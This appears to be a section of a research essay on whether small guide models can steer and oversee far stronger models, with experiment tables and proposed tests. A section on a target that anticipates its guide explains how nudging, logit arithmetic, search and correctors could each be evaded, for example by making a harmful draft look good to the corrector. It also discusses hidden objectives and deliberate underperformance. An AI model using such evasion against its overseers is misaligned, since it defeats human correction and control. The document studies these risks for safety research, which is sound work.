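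A small guide can also pass on what it learned from a stronger teacher. GPT-4 wrote many of the corrections used to train Aligner, and the 1.5B guide in ThinkLogit learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, which is far stronger than the 32B target. People overseeing a superhuman system would have no such teacher.

Suppose a guide chooses between a good plan and a bad one for a system that would otherwise choose at random. The guide picks the good plan 80% of the time when people can check the plans, but only 40% of the time when nobody can, because bad plans that can't be checked tend to look better. Every test that people can run therefore shows a gain of 30 points over the 50% expected by chance. But if nobody can check nine in ten of the system's plans, the guide picks the good plan only 44% of the time overall, and the system would do better without it.

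### How large the tested gaps were

The strongest numerical support for the analogy is the difference in size between guides and targets:

| Experiment | Guide | Target | Size ratio | What decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, reviews and summaries | GPT-2, 124M | Llama-3-8B | 65 | Gold reward |
| Ji and colleagues | 2B corrector | Llama-2-70B-Chat | 35 | GPT-4 |
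| Mitchell and colleagues | 7B pair | Falcon, 180B | 26 | GPT-4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5B pair | Qwen2.5-32B | 21 | Known answers |
| Fei and colleagues | 1B to 7B | 7B to 70B | 7 to 14 | Known answers, GPT-4o |
| Zhou and colleagues, chat | 7B pairs | 70B models | 10 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Xu and colleagues | 7B reward model | Tulu-2-70B | 10 | GPT-4 |
| Jin and colleagues | 1.7B and 3.8B critics | 8B and 14B | 4 to 5 | Known answers |

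The size ratio between two models is a poor guide to which is better at a task. On film reviews, the tuned GPT-2 did much better by itself than Llama-3-8B, which is 65 times larger. The 1.5B guide in ThinkLogit also scored slightly higher than its 32B target on AIME 2024. Summarising Reddit posts is a fairer test because most of Zhou and colleagues' targets summarised better than the tuned GPT-2, and the search still improved them.

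Even a real difference in ability between two models of the same generation is a poor stand-in for the gap between people and a superhuman system, because both models learned from much the same human writing through similar training. When the larger model does better, it usually uses a method that also appears somewhere in the small model's training data and that people recognise as good once they see it. A superhuman system might use methods that nobody has written down. A small model guiding it would not have learned to prefer those methods from its training data, and might steer the system back toward a familiar but worse approach.

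Results on pairs of small models can also fail to carry over to larger models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a method that AI agents found using a 0.5B teacher and a 4B student gave no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.

Win rates measure the gap better than parameter counts do. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), models play games in which a "Guard", usually the less capable player, tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting round its oversight. The results give each model an Elo rating for that game, on the scale used in chess. A player rated $d$ points above its opponent should win with probability

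$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

which is 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead. The researchers compare each game rating with a rating of general ability. Their model of the relation has two bends. Skill at a game stays flat, then rises with general ability, then levels off. The same difference in general ability can therefore mean a large difference in one game and none in another.

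The AlpacaEval results can be roughly converted to this scale. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the two 7B guides had win rates of 13.2% and 9.5%, and the target, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had 34.4%. The target is therefore about 215 to 280 points above its guides and should beat them roughly four times out of five. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, is about 110 points above the target. Tests of oversight need a judge weaker than the target, but then nobody can determine the win rates on open-ended work. Games avoid this problem because their rules decide who has won.

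### What a weak overseer might be asked to do

"Oversight" covers several jobs, and the published results bear on them very unevenly.

Steering works best for setting tone and norms. Small guides have made targets politer, less toxic, better organised and more willing to refuse. Ji and colleagues note that safety is easier to assess than helpfulness, and that a model can improve its safety simply by declining requests. But some norms require the guide to understand more. To enforce a rule such as "ask before taking an irreversible step", a guide has to recognise the irreversible step, which may be one line in a long program that the guide cannot follow.

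Chunk-level search and best-of-n choose between options, and there is evidence that weak guidance can help with this. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, cites several cases in which feedback from a small, specialised checker improved a strong model in some respect. This guidance is limited by how well the checker can tell the options apart. In the test of 15 models described earlier, one checker caught far fewer wrong maths answers from a strong writer than from a weak one.

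Spotting errors is harder for a corrector, which can do more harm than good when a strong target is nearly always right. Jin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having the weak model write only a critique. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. In one pair, Phi-4-mini (3.8B) criticised Phi-4 (14B), and in the other, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B. The last column comes from a version in which the researchers picked out a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, if there was one, and reused it for every answer:

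| Test (% of questions solved) | Strong model alone | With weak critic | With a misleading critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, any of 16 attempts | 83.8 | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| IFEval, one attempt | 61.6 | 72.1 | 68.3 |
| IFEval, any of 16 attempts | 77.8 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, one attempt | 71.7 | 75.0 | not tested |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, any of 16 attempts | 86.7 | 90.0 | not tested |

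Qwen3-1.7B solved only 40% of the AIME problems in one attempt, yet a model that solved 72% scored higher with Qwen3-1.7B's critiques. This setup represents human oversight better than most steering experiments do, because the critic doesn't have to know the answer.

With one attempt, the critic added only about three correct answers out of 198 on GPQA and two out of 60 on AIME. Its large one-attempt gain was on IFEval, where a program can check whether the model followed instructions such as a word limit. The 16-attempt scores count a question as solved if any attempt is right, so benefiting from them requires already knowing the right answer. GPQA is also multiple choice, so any prompt that makes a model switch options will raise its 16-attempt score.

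The strong model also wrote twice as much with the critic, since it answered and then revised. Comparing 16 unaided answers with eight criticised and revised ones shrinks the critic's lead on GPQA from 6.6 points to 2.5, and on AIME the strong model does slightly better alone. The lead on IFEval remains about 10 points, but even the misleading critiques helped a great deal there, which suggests that much of the gain came from the second try. Jin and colleagues did not test having the strong model revise its answer without a critique. When they later trained the strong model on critiques, they kept only those that led to a correct answer, and an overseer who can't solve the problem couldn't apply that filter.

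Detecting deception is a separate task that none of the steering results address. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* lists things an overseer would want to know, such as when a model deliberately underperforms, whether it has an objective it wouldn't admit to, and whether its written reasoning led to its answer or only justified it afterwards. A guide outputs token scores, which don't show why the target wrote a text. If a model was hiding an objective, steering might make its text more polite while the objective stayed hidden. Research on AI control, which designs safeguards for strong models that may be working against their users, addresses this risk more directly.

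### A target that anticipates its guide

A capable large model with aims of its own might take into account the small model steering it. No steering experiment has tested this, so for now we can only reason about how each method would fail.

Nudging uses its guide only when the target is unsure, so a target that is confident in a harmful course gets no oversight. Logit arithmetic acts on every token, but if the target favours a token strongly enough, its lead outweighs the guides' shift. Search can only choose among candidates the target writes. If the target writes an acceptable plan once in 100 attempts, a set of 16 candidates will include one only about 15% of the time, and the guide still has to recognise it. A corrector has the most power because it writes the final text, but Aligner's training teaches it to copy drafts that look good, so a target could get a harmful draft through by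 making it look good to Aligner.

A frozen target could do this only with what it had already learned and the text in front of it, but that may be enough. The guides and the papers describing these methods are public, so later targets may have been trained on text about them. A target may also detect words in its own answer that it would not have produced. As described earlier, reasoning models given a long passage about a different problem got back to the right answer about three times in four. That is useful when the inserted passage is a mistake, but a target pursuing another aim might return to that aim just as reliably after a guide's correction. If developers train a later model on steered answers, as Ji and colleagues propose, that model would get a signal about its overseer during training.

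The same issue comes up in the comments under the Transluce post, where one reply expresses the hope that a sufficiently powerful overseer could catch a scheming model. The commenter objects that a more powerful model could learn to deceive its overseer, even one that is superhuman at grading outputs. That hope may or may not be justified for Transluce's specialised assistants, but it doesn't apply to steering, because the guide is weak by design.

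The nearest evidence comes from training. Yang and colleagues found that a competing goal caused strong models to make errors, some of them where their weak supervisor was unsure, and that this effect grew with the capability gap between the models. A large model that exploited the small model steering it would produce the same pattern. But the pattern can also arise without the large model anticipating what the small one will do, and nobody has looked for it in steered models.

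### Experiments that would settle it

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes a useful experimental template. Researchers choose tasks at which specialists succeed but unaided people and current models fail. People without the expertise then attempt the tasks with a model's help, and researchers compare their answers with the specialists'. In a steering experiment, the small guide model would take the place of the people without expertise.

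Mathematics now offers a way to test whether weak guidance helps beyond what the guide can verify. The test needs no stronger judge, because a program can check a formal proof that no overseer could follow. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely by itself. Researchers could train a guide only on short proofs that it can verify, then use it to select among a strong target's attempts at much harder theorems. Neither the guide nor whoever chooses the settings would see the checker's verdicts. Nothing stronger than the guide should label its training data, or the test would again measure a stronger teacher. As a control, researchers would shuffle the guide's scores among the candidates. The guidance would pass this test if real scores led to more valid proofs than shuffled ones, on theorems where the guide does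 no better than chance at telling a valid proof from one with a planted flaw.

A second experiment would keep one guide and one number of candidates and vary the target, from 7B up to the largest open models of several generations. Zhou and colleagues found no clear decline in the gains from search as the targets improved, but this is only a first hint because the 70B targets had fewer candidates and all five targets were weaker than the judge. Plotting the gain against the difference in ability between guide and target would show whether the gain levels off, shrinks to nothing or turns negative, and at what difference.

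The hardest experiment, and the most informative one for oversight, needs targets that pursue another aim. Yang and colleagues gave their strong models extra reward during training for harmful predictions, and a similar method could produce targets that, for example, leave a weakness in some of the code they write. One team would train these targets and keep the aim secret, and another would train the guide without knowing what to look for. Each target would then run under three conditions:

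- with no information about the guide
- with a description of the guide in its prompt
- after training in which the guide scored its answers

If a target misbehaves more often once it has read about the guide, it is anticipating the guide. Researchers would need about 430 tasks per condition to detect a rise from 5% to 10% of tasks by the usual statistical standards. They should also report results separately for faults the guide can recognise and faults it can't. If only the recognisable faults became less common, steering would be a filter for known faults. A drop in the faults the guide can't recognise would be the first direct evidence that a weak guide can improve a strong system in ways the guide can't check. If that drop disappeared when the target had read a description of the guide, steering would work only while the guide stayed secret, and most guides in this literature are public.
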